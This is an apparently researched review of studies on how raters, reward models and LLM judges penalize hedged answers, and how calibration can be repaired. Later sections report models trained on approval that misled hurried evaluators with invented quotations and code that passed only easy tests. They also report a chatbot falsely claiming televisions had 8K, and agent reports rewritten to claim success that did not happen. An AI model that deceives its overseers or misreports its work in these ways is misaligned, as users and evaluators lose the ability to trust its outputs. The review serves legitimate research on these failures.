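People might judge doubt differently when it comes from a chatbot. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* by asking 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any source, and three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half of the answers were wrong.

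One group saw no hedges. A second group saw answers of which half opened with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems," and a third saw answers of which half opened with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems." The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong. Afterwards, participants rated the system on scales from 1 to 5.

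| Hedges in the AI's answers | Desire to use the system | Belief that it is trustworthy | Confidence in its answers | Questions participants got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 3.90 | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person | 2.91 | 3.86 | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal | 3.36 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 67.9% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's desire to use the system, and impersonal hedges did not. Yet the people who saw first-person hedges got more questions right than those who saw none. If developers trained a model on users' desire to use it, they could remove the wording that helped users most. (People without the AI did slightly better still, at 74.2%, because the system was wrong so often.)

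Impersonal hedges still lowered people's confidence in an answer, from 3.95 to 3.65, compared with a fall from 3.88 to 3.44 for first-person hedges. People could therefore doubt an answer without wanting to use the system less. This may be because only 7.4% attributed impersonal hedges to the system's own limitations, compared with 20.7% for first-person hedges. With impersonal hedges, participants more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

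This fits the difference between unsure advisers and uncertain advice, but the word "I" may also contribute. According to *"I am certain" is less credible than "It is certain"* (2024), first-person wording can make a speaker less credible even when it expresses certainty.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about preference ratings. Each participant saw one version of the system, so nobody compared a hedged answer with an unhedged one. Wanting to use a system after eight answers is also different from judging a single answer. Both kinds of hedge replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so people may have disliked the less direct opening as well as the doubt, but that can't explain why they reacted differently to the two hedges. Kim and colleagues also excluded 38% of the responses they collected, under rules set in advance, so their participants were probably more attentive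 than typical raters.

Impersonal wording doesn't guarantee that people will rely on an answer. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants relied on answers that began with "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, the same rate as for "I'm not sure, maybe it's." They relied on answers that began with "It's most likely it's" 84% of the time.

### What raters may be objecting to

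People in these experiments penalized "I'm not sure, but" whether it came from a person or an AI system, and they penalized "probably" from a person. They did not penalize ranges, percentages or "more likely," and impersonal hedges did not put them off the AI system. This matters for preference data because language models often use the kind of hedge that people penalized. When Zhou and colleagues collected hedges from chat models, they found "I'm not sure" 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times.

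The penalties in the preference data could therefore come entirely from raters who don't dislike uncertainty itself. Suppose that a fifth of the responses Zhou and colleagues counted as hedged were admissions of inability, and that these won 26% of their comparisons, as such admissions did in Pasch's Arena data. If the other hedged responses won exactly half of theirs, the overall win rate would be about 45%. Zhou and colleagues' win rate for hedged texts against plain ones is probably close to 45.5%. The true share of admissions is unknown, but it wouldn't have to be large to produce the whole penalty. Evasive answers could likewise account for part or all of the penalties on doubt in Anthropic's data and on cautious framing in Arena votes.

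A better test would use questions that a model answers correctly about 70% of the time and show raters the same answer in several forms. Raters who dislike only uninformative answers should like "There's about a 70% chance that it was 1648" at least as much as "It was 1648," because they can use the percentage to judge how far to trust the date. Raters who dislike uncertainty itself should prefer "It was 1648." None of the studies of preference data reports separate results for numerical estimates, so they cannot distinguish these two kinds of rater.

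The sports results don't settle how such a test would turn out. Nobody can know the score of a game before it's played, so an adviser who gives a percentage doesn't look ignorant. But the date of a treaty is on record, so a model that gives a date with 70% confidence shows that it lacks a fact it could have learned. Raters might treat that percentage much like "I'm not sure."

If raters mainly dislike vague hedges and unsure speakers, rather than uncertainty itself, developers could train models to give calibrated estimates and explain where the doubt comes from, without changing any labels. Impersonal hedges would be a worse solution. Raters may prefer "It's not clear when the treaty was signed" to "I don't know," but the first statement is false if historians agree on the date.

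## Reward models and automated judges penalize uncertainty too

Even if raters mainly dislike vague hedges, a model trained on their choices may learn something different, because a reward model or another language model judges most of its responses during training. These automated judges can copy the raters' preferences, exaggerate them, or develop preferences the raters never had.

Win rates from automated judges are hard to compare with those from people, because a reward model gives the same text the same score every time. Suppose a hedge lowers that score by 0.16, the gap that corresponds to raters picking the plain version 54% of the time. The model will then rank the plain version higher in every pair where nothing else differs. A 100% win rate shows that the model penalizes hedging, but not by how much. To measure the size of the penalty, researchers have to weigh the hedge against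 something else that matters, such as whether the answer is right.

### A confidence score on every answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence whatever the quality of the response. They took pairs from RewardBench, a test set of chosen and rejected responses, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of each response. The scores were random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. An instruction at the start of the prompt explained the scale. The researchers compared four conditions:

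- the original chosen and rejected responses, without scores
- the chosen response with low confidence against the rejected response with high confidence
- two copies of the chosen response, one with high confidence and one with low
- two copies of the rejected response, one with high confidence and one with low

Without confidence scores, the reward models usually ranked the chosen response higher. When the rejected response had the high score, they ranked it higher far more often. When two copies of the same response differed only in their scores, the reward models consistently favored the copy with high confidence, even if the response was a rejected one. Leng and colleagues plot the counts but don't give an overall percentage. The effect varied in strength between reward models and was weaker without the instruction that explained the scale.

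Favoring high confidence is reasonable for chosen responses, which are usually better. It is harder to defend for rejected responses, although a rejected response may be correct and just less well written. Some of the prompts also have no right answer. One asks how to detail a car, and it is unclear what a confidence of 2 out of 10 would mean there.

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. One, PPO-M, corrects the reward model. They collected pairs of responses from 12 public datasets, mostly keeping pairs that clearly differed in quality, and added random confidence scores. They then trained the reward model further so that high confidence raises the reward of a chosen response and lowers that of a rejected one.

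The other change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. The training software removes the confidence score from the response, gets a reward r for the rest, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A response with a reward of 2 would get 2.8 if it stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 20%. A response with a reward of 0 would get −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. High confidence therefore raises the reward only for responses that score above average.

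The table shows the calibration error for Llama 3 8B when it had to answer directly, without working through the question. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence, so lower is better. In the control column, the researchers asked the model for confidence scores during PPO but kept the original reward model.

| Test | Before PPO | PPO | PPO with confidence scores | PPO-M | PPO-C |
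|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

The control and PPO-M used the same prompts and differed only in the reward model. Training with the repaired reward model lowered the error on all six tests, by 2 to 15 points. This is good evidence that a reward model that favors confident answers makes the trained model overstate its confidence. The control's stated confidence was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. It scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on every test, on a measure where 0.5 is chance, and PPO-M's scores were only somewhat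 better, between 0.49 and 0.61.

The evidence that ordinary PPO worsens calibration is weaker. Leng and colleagues conclude that it does, but in these results calibration error fell on four of the six tests, probably because the model's accuracy rose.

Both repairs, PPO-M and PPO-C, leave the model very overconfident. After ordinary PPO, the model got 11% of the mathematics problems right, while its stated confidence was about 99%. PPO-C reduced that confidence to about 91%, with accuracy nearly unchanged. Neither repair changed the score much on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, where ordinary PPO reached 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. Strengthening the PPO-C adjustment improved calibration but slightly lowered scores on such tests.

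The same idea works for DPO. It cut a Mistral 7B model's error on TruthfulQA from 29 points to 10, while extra training on the same pairs without confidence scores cut it to 21.

PPO-M and PPO-C don't require anyone to check whether an answer is right, which saves work but also limits them. PPO-M relies on the preference labels, and PPO-C relies on the reward. If raters chose some responses because they missed errors in assertive text, as Hosking and colleagues' raters often did, both methods would train the model to be confident about those errors.

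### Hedged right answers against plain wrong ones

*One Bias After Another* reports a test that expressed doubt in more ordinary language than "Confidence: 2" and used complete answers instead of the bare phrases that Zhou and colleagues had scored. The researchers compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X," using right and wrong answers to questions from four benchmarks.

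They argue that a reward model that is competent at a task should rank answers in this order, from best to worst: plain and right, hedged and right, hedged and wrong, plain and wrong. A hedge could then lower a right answer's score, but never below a wrong answer's.

Three of the five reward models came from the developer Skywork, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and an older one from OpenAssistant. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows each model's drop and how often a hedged right answer beat a plain wrong one on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge.

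| Reward model | Drop in accuracy | Drop after repair | Hedged right answer wins on MMLU | Same, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 30.6 | −1.5 | 30.9% | 78.2% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 27.1 | 0.8 | 46.3% | 73.0% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 23.1 | 1.8 | 55.6% | 79.9% |
| Ai2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 22.6 | 0.5 | 56.8% | 81.3% |
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 9.4 | −3.6 | 46.0% | 50.5% |

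Three of the five reward models ranked the wrong answer higher more than half the time, so the penalty is both consistent and, in many cases, large enough to outweigh correctness. OpenAssistant's model had the smallest drop in accuracy, but this doesn't show that it is fair. In a separate test on school mathematics, it did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

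When both answers were wrong, the hedged one should have scored higher. Skywork's Llama-based model scored it higher between 0.7% and 10% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The one clear exception among all the results was Ai2's model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where the hedged answer scored higher 63% of the time.

The repair changes the reward model's internal numbers and requires no retraining. Just before it produces a reward, the model represents the response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers then proceed as follows:

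1. They feed the reward model the same answers with and without the hedge, and average the lists for each group.
2. They subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that represents hedging.
3. For every new response, they remove the part of h that lies along p, and compute the reward from what is left:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

Most reward models compute the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers. For these models, the repair makes the average effect of the hedge exactly zero on the examples used to find p. The hedge can still raise or lower the reward for a single answer, so the preference for or against hedging can still depend on the question.

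On questions the reward model got right by itself, it still scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 55.5 to 76.5% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 64 to 100% before the repair. On questions it got wrong, the hedged version won more often in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

This pattern is sensible, but it depends on the reward model's knowledge, which may be greater or less than that of the language model in training. A language model with high confidence in a fact could then earn more reward by hedging, only because the reward model lacks that knowledge.

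Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the repair. The repair also worked on responses unlike the short answers used to build it. In 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where it changed the winner, GPT-5.1 rated the new winners as more uncertain than the old ones (3.3 versus 2.4 out of 10).

But removing too much of the direction can do harm. The researchers also tested labels of low, medium and high confidence, similar to Leng and colleagues' scores, and measured how the label a reward model favored correlated with the correctness of its own choice. The full repair raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, presumably because the direction also carried useful information about confidence. A half-strength repair avoided this loss, so developers would have to tune the repair's strength for each reward model.

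The study did not train a language model on the repaired rewards for uncertainty, so it is unknown how much of the effect would remain after training, when a model can find other ways to earn reward by sounding sure. All the questions had answers the researchers could check, unlike many requests to a chatbot.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use general-purpose language models to grade responses, both to rank finished models and to label some preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback. When a model labels the data, its biases can enter the training data with no human involved.

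*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests five LLM judges. GPT-4o inserted hedges or strengtheners into existing answers, using the 20 most common phrases of each kind from Zhou and colleagues' list, and people checked the edited answers. In one task, the judge decided whether a response was correct, given the question and a reference answer. In another, it picked the correct response from a pair, without a reference answer.

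| Judge | Accepts correct answers, plain | Accepts correct answers, hedged | Picks the correct response, both plain | Picks the correct response when only it is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

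The first two columns of figures are for answers written by GPT-4. In those columns, even with the reference answer, GPT-4o rejected about a fifth of the correct answers once they were hedged, after accepting them without a hedge. GPT-4 Turbo was the exception in this task, but it also lost accuracy on pairs. Strengtheners usually lowered results too, though less than hedges did, which matches the order of Zhou and colleagues' reward model scores.

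More capable judges were generally less affected, and all five judges are now old, so current ones may do better. The bias was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% once the stronger model's answers contained hedges. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a loss of about 1.6 units of reward. The loss is roughly nine times the gap implied by the 45.5% win rate that raters probably gave hedged text in Zhou and colleagues' data.

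That ratio overstates the difference between judges and raters because the inserted hedges were often strong and out of place. One example adds doubt about the first prime number after 50, and a judge has some reason to mark down doubt about simple arithmetic. Hedges in preference data are milder, and some are justified.

The paper also compares judges with people on the same task. Nine participants, three per style, checked 100 answers in each style with the reference answer available. They were right 87.3% of the time for both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% of the time for hedged ones. The researchers conclude that people are not biased against hedges in this task.

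The comparison is less decisive than it looks. With 300 judgments per style, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±5 points. Overall accuracy also understates any bias, because a judge who rejects hedged answers too readily will also correctly reject more wrong ones. Calculated the same way, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points, and a drop that large among the human judges would be more than chance would explain. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell by only about 1 point, which the study could not have detected in humans.

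The participants also had an easier job than Hosking and colleagues' raters, who had to find errors themselves. The two studies are compatible, because people may ignore a hedge when they can see that the answer is right and use it as a clue when they can't. GPT-4o penalized the hedge even when it had access to the answer.

### Automated judges can disagree with people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, provide further evidence that an automated judge's preferences may not come from raters. They compared reward models with people on five features of responses, including vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. This is different from hedging, because a vague claim such as "Exercise supports health and well-being" can be made without expressing any doubt.

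For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to be vaguer, then rewrote that version to be specific again. Comparing the two rewrites separates the effect of vagueness from the effect of rewriting. Four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, favored the vague version about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half of cases, which is worse than chance. Language models acting as judges also favored vague answers more than people did.

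Only three people judged vagueness, all of them the study's own authors, because the questions were about research on language processing and required expertise. They knew what the study was about and may value specific answers more than ordinary users do. For the other features, the researchers hired raters through Prolific. Reward models and people disagreed in only about 15% of cases on list formatting, but in more than half on jargon.

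Jargon is an example of how a reward model might enlarge a small tendency in its training data. In a sample of the Skywork training data, when only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, the reward models favored the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with only 20.9% for people. The slight advantage in the training data may have come from something else, such as the expertise of the people or models that wrote those responses. A reward model can't separate the jargon from such causes and may reward the jargon itself.

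The same thing could happen with hedges if hedged responses in the training data are more often wrong or evasive. So the 22.6-point drop in *One Bias After Another* is strong evidence about how reward models behave, but weak evidence about what raters prefer. Skywork also used AI models to help curate its newer preference data, making its preferences even harder to trace to people.

If reward models penalize hedges and favor broad claims, training may push models towards vagueness. A model that is unsure of a date can answer "I think it was 1648," or it can leave the date out and write a confident paragraph about the complex diplomacy of the period. The paragraph contains nothing a reader could check and find wrong, but it is less useful than the hedged date.

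To reduce this bias in reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to be vague, and kept the chosen response as the winner. Training on 1,000 such pairs reduced the models' disagreement with people on vagueness by about 23 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 36). Average scores on RewardBench barely changed.

This method keeps the raters' original verdicts, whereas Movva and colleagues swapped the labels for refusals. A developer could adapt it to hedges by adding a hedge to both responses in a pair, or a strengthener to the rejected one, so that neither wording predicts the winner. But corrections can go too far. The same method slightly increased disagreement with people on list formatting and sycophancy, though both increases were small enough to be due to chance.

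### Overconfidence without any raters

A model could become overconfident even if no person or reward model ever judged its tone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem to tests that grade every answer as right or wrong. On such a test, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. A guess might score 1, so guessing always has the better expected score.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model knows the answers to 60 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it admits that it doesn't know those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it can expect to get 8 of them right and 32 wrong, for a score of 68. A developer who picks the model with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

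A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

on average. This is positive only when p is above 75%, so the model should answer when it is more than 75% sure and otherwise say that it doesn't know. In the example, guessing would now be expected to score −28, against 60 for honesty. A cost of 1 point instead of 3 would put the threshold at 50%.

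Few tests give credit for expressing uncertainty. In a review of popular leaderboards, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* identifies only one evaluation that does, WildBench, and the credit is minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give none, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software problems. Developers advertise their models with these scores, so they have a reason to favor training that produces guesses. Using right-or-wrong grading as the reward during training encourages guessing more directly.

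Right-or-wrong grading would explain why a model stops saying "I don't know" better than it would explain why a model stops hedging. A grader that checks only the answer gives "I think it was 1648" the same mark as "It was 1648," so a model gains nothing by dropping "I think." Raters and reward models that score hedged answers lower would explain why the model drops it.

The two causes can overlap because many right-or-wrong tests use a language model as the grader. GPT-4o rejected many correct answers once they contained a hedge, even when it had the reference answer. A test that uses such a grader penalizes hedging even if it is meant to measure only correctness.

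An overconfident model is therefore not evidence of biased raters. Leng and colleagues' control shows that a reward model can cause overconfidence, but not where the reward model's preference for confident answers came from. Researchers could test whether it came from raters by labeling the same pairs of responses twice, once with raters' choices and once based only on which answer is correct. They could then train a reward model on each set of labels, and a language model against each reward model. If the language model trained with the raters' reward model hedged less than the other at the same accuracy, the raters would be the likely cause.

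## Raters approve wrong work after models are trained on their approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), but measured whether people accepted wrong work rather than how often models hedged. They trained models on rewards designed to imitate human approval and, as a control, on correctness. People then checked the models' work under a time limit. Training on imitated approval left the models about as accurate as before, but people accepted more of their wrong answers and wrong programs. Critics later found serious flaws in the training of the question-answering models, so the study is better evidence about hurried raters than about the effects of ordinary training.

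### Checking a passage or a program

In the question task, the model was asked about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages came from the QuALITY dataset and averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. Several people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of difficult coding exercises. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests APPS supplies for that problem, an average of 34.

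Wen and colleagues started with small models, Llama 2 7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programs. They trained them with PPO on three rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments in an earlier study of debate.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from Arena votes.
- For programs, a simple rule gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

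The programming reward therefore contained no human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose the rule because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, mostly simple ones. The rule's scores correlated with the evaluators' later judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

The evaluators were more qualified than typical crowdworkers. For the questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, through the freelancing site Upwork. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, enough to read about a fifth of it at a normal speed. For the programs, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run the code and write their own test cases. Both groups had passed a trial round that removed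 careless evaluators, and both earned more for correct judgments. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

### What the evaluators accepted

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
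| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. Each comparison used only about 100 wrong outputs, so the estimates are imprecise: a rough 95% confidence interval for the 18-point increase in programming runs from about 5 to 32 points.

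In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points. Since accuracy hardly moved, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose much more than approval, which implies that they also rejected more correct answers. By the end they were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

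Reduced effort does not explain the increase in evaluators' errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the model was trained. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors on the trained model's work, as did 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question conditions. With only ten programmers, the programming result is just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

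As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded only true correctness. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong work rose much less. Most of the increase under imitated approval therefore came from that reward rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

### How the errors became harder to notice

Before training, the question-answering model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one example, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. It also cited real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even an evaluator who looked them up.

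After training, the programming model's wrong programs typically passed all three to five of the evaluators' own tests, whereas its earlier wrong programs usually failed the first one. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators struggled to follow the code and had to rely on their tests. These programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for, such as reading past the end of a list.

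Some of these programs may have been closer to correct than the ones they replaced, because a program counts as wrong whether it fails one test or all of them. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests and the earlier program passed none. In another, the trained model's program passed 26.8% and the earlier program passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the earlier program's error.

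### Approval without any change in hedging

These results don't show that raters penalize hedging. Evaluators saw the programs without any message from the model, so confident wording could not have swayed them. In the question task, the paper's examples from before and after training open with the same hedge, "I think Answer B is right" (or A). A hedge count like Zhou and colleagues' would be the same for both openings, although evaluators found one argument much more convincing.

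Wen and colleagues also never showed evaluators the same wrong work with and without an admission of its faults, so we don't know which version they would have preferred. But the study suggests that admitting a fault might lose a model approval even when raters have nothing against doubt, because the admission can alert them to an error they would have missed. The evaluators had to decide whether the work was correct, and they accepted 30% of wrong programs even before the model was trained. If the model had pointed out the fault in one of those programs, most evaluators would presumably have rejected it.

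### Flaws in the training

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the study's code and reran part of its training. It found that the reward models for the question-answering task never received the passage, so they could not distinguish true answers from false ones. The model being trained received only an opening excerpt of fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of these excerpts did not contain enough information to answer the question.

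Under those conditions, a model can earn more reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the Arena-based reward, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The original model's accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%, no better than guessing between two answers.

They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so training on this reward now made the model more truthful. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

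Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues regard withholding the passage from the reward model as part of the design, because real raters cannot check a long document in the time they have. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text does not discuss the omission. The defense is only partly convincing, because a rater with three minutes can find some of the evidence, while the reward model had none. The training therefore encouraged empty persuasion more strongly than real raters would.

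The critique does not overturn two parts of the study. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and its results do not depend on how the model came to write its arguments. People who had the passage in front of them still accepted 65 to 70% of the wrong answers. The critique is also less damaging to the programming result. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, and nobody has retrained the model without these limits. But the reward could at least detect programs that failed simple tests, so it remains plausible that a model rewarded for passing easy tests learns to pass the easy tests people write.

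### Programmers checking ChatGPT's answers

Hurried raters also miss errors in the output of an ordinary commercial product. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers with those that programmers had accepted on the question site Stack Overflow. In the final version, published in 2024, 52% of 517 ChatGPT answers contained incorrect information. The study used the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, so the error rate is weak evidence about current models.

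In one test, 12 programmers, mostly students, each had 20 minutes to compare ChatGPT's answers with human answers, and got through about five questions. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All of them ran code from at least one answer, but they still failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time.

When asked why, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe the answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors. Two said they trusted ChatGPT because it wrote like a human. These reasons are consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters missed errors in assertive text.

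The participants rated the human answers as more correct than ChatGPT's (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5) and preferred them 65% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer, 77% were wrong, which is less striking given that ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

In a separate sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT used about 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", than the human writers. It did not use significantly more words of certainty. Using fewer tentative words may have helped ChatGPT's answers seem reliable, but Kabir and colleagues did not test this, and the participants talked mostly about thoroughness and clear writing.

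### Later models and other rewards

Newer studies support parts of Wen and colleagues' result, but none repeats it with corrected training and human evaluators. The most similar is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise shoppers, restaurant customers and students. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and rated each conversation as soon as it ended. During training, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customer's choices fell. In the shopping task, customers were worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

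One of the paper's examples is close to a choice between candor and a false claim of success. A customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. Liang and colleagues trained another version on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned how the purchase turned out, and that version admitted that none of the televisions qualified. The simulated customer could not check product details during the conversation, so it could not mark down a false claim in its immediate ratings. In a user study, real people were also more satisfied and got more value from their choices with the second kind of training. But a language model supplied the training feedback, so the experiment shows what uninformed ratings can do, not how often human raters give them.

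Rewarding correctness may not solve the problem either, despite the encouraging control in Wen and colleagues' study. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. Rewarding the models only for correct answers made their solutions harder for people to check in limited time. When the researchers also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, people judged the solutions more accurately, but the model solved fewer problems than when trained on correctness alone.

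Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable*, found something similar in an 8-billion-parameter model that describes images. After training on correctness alone, its accuracy rose from 61% to 77% on the researchers' test, but people detected only 60% of its false descriptions, down from 70%. Adding a larger penalty for errors that people tend to miss raised detection to 77%. Only ten people took part. The drop in detection may also have a harmless cause, since a model that stops making obvious mistakes is left with the subtle ones. That cannot explain the increase Wen and colleagues found, because their models became no more accurate and the comparison used the same problems.

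These results are stronger evidence that quick checks are unreliable than of what RLHF usually does. Current models make fewer errors than the ones in these experiments, but the remaining errors may be harder to find in three or ten minutes.

More explanation from the model does not reliably help people catch its mistakes. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked AI answers using AI-written explanations relied on the answers more and caught fewer wrong ones. Showing them relevant passages from the source document was a better compromise between speed and accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of answers people judged correct that were actually wrong. That share was lowest when the explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer.

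## How far the findings carry over to agent status reports

The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study judged code without any message from the model. An AI agent normally hands over its work with a status report, and a busy user may read only the report. If raters penalize candor in these reports as they seem to penalize doubt in chat answers, training could teach agents to hide unfinished work.

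No published study appears to have tested directly whether this bias extends to agent status reports, by showing human raters, or a reward model trained on human preferences, the same agent run described once candidly and once as a success. Researchers usually compare an agent's report with the record of what it did, without studying how readers respond. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), for example, measures gaps between coding agents' work and their reports but includes no behavioral study with end users.

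### The closest tests used automated judges

The study closest to this question is Advani (2026), *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. It uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers' requests for refunds or flight changes and a program checks the database afterwards. Advani took 50 runs in which the agent had failed and admitted it, and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message as a confident report of success. The tool calls stayed the same. In one run, the agent originally said it couldn't process a refund and would transfer the customer to a person, but in the rewrite it said the refund had gone through.

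GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the 45 runs whose original message contained an explicit marker of failure. Each model changed its verdict on 11 of them (24%, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 14 to 39%). So the wording of a report can change an automated judge's verdict on identical work. But this is a small test from an appendix, and GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and judged them. The judges also decided only whether the task was complete, so accepting a false report was a factual error, which is different from a bias against honest reports.

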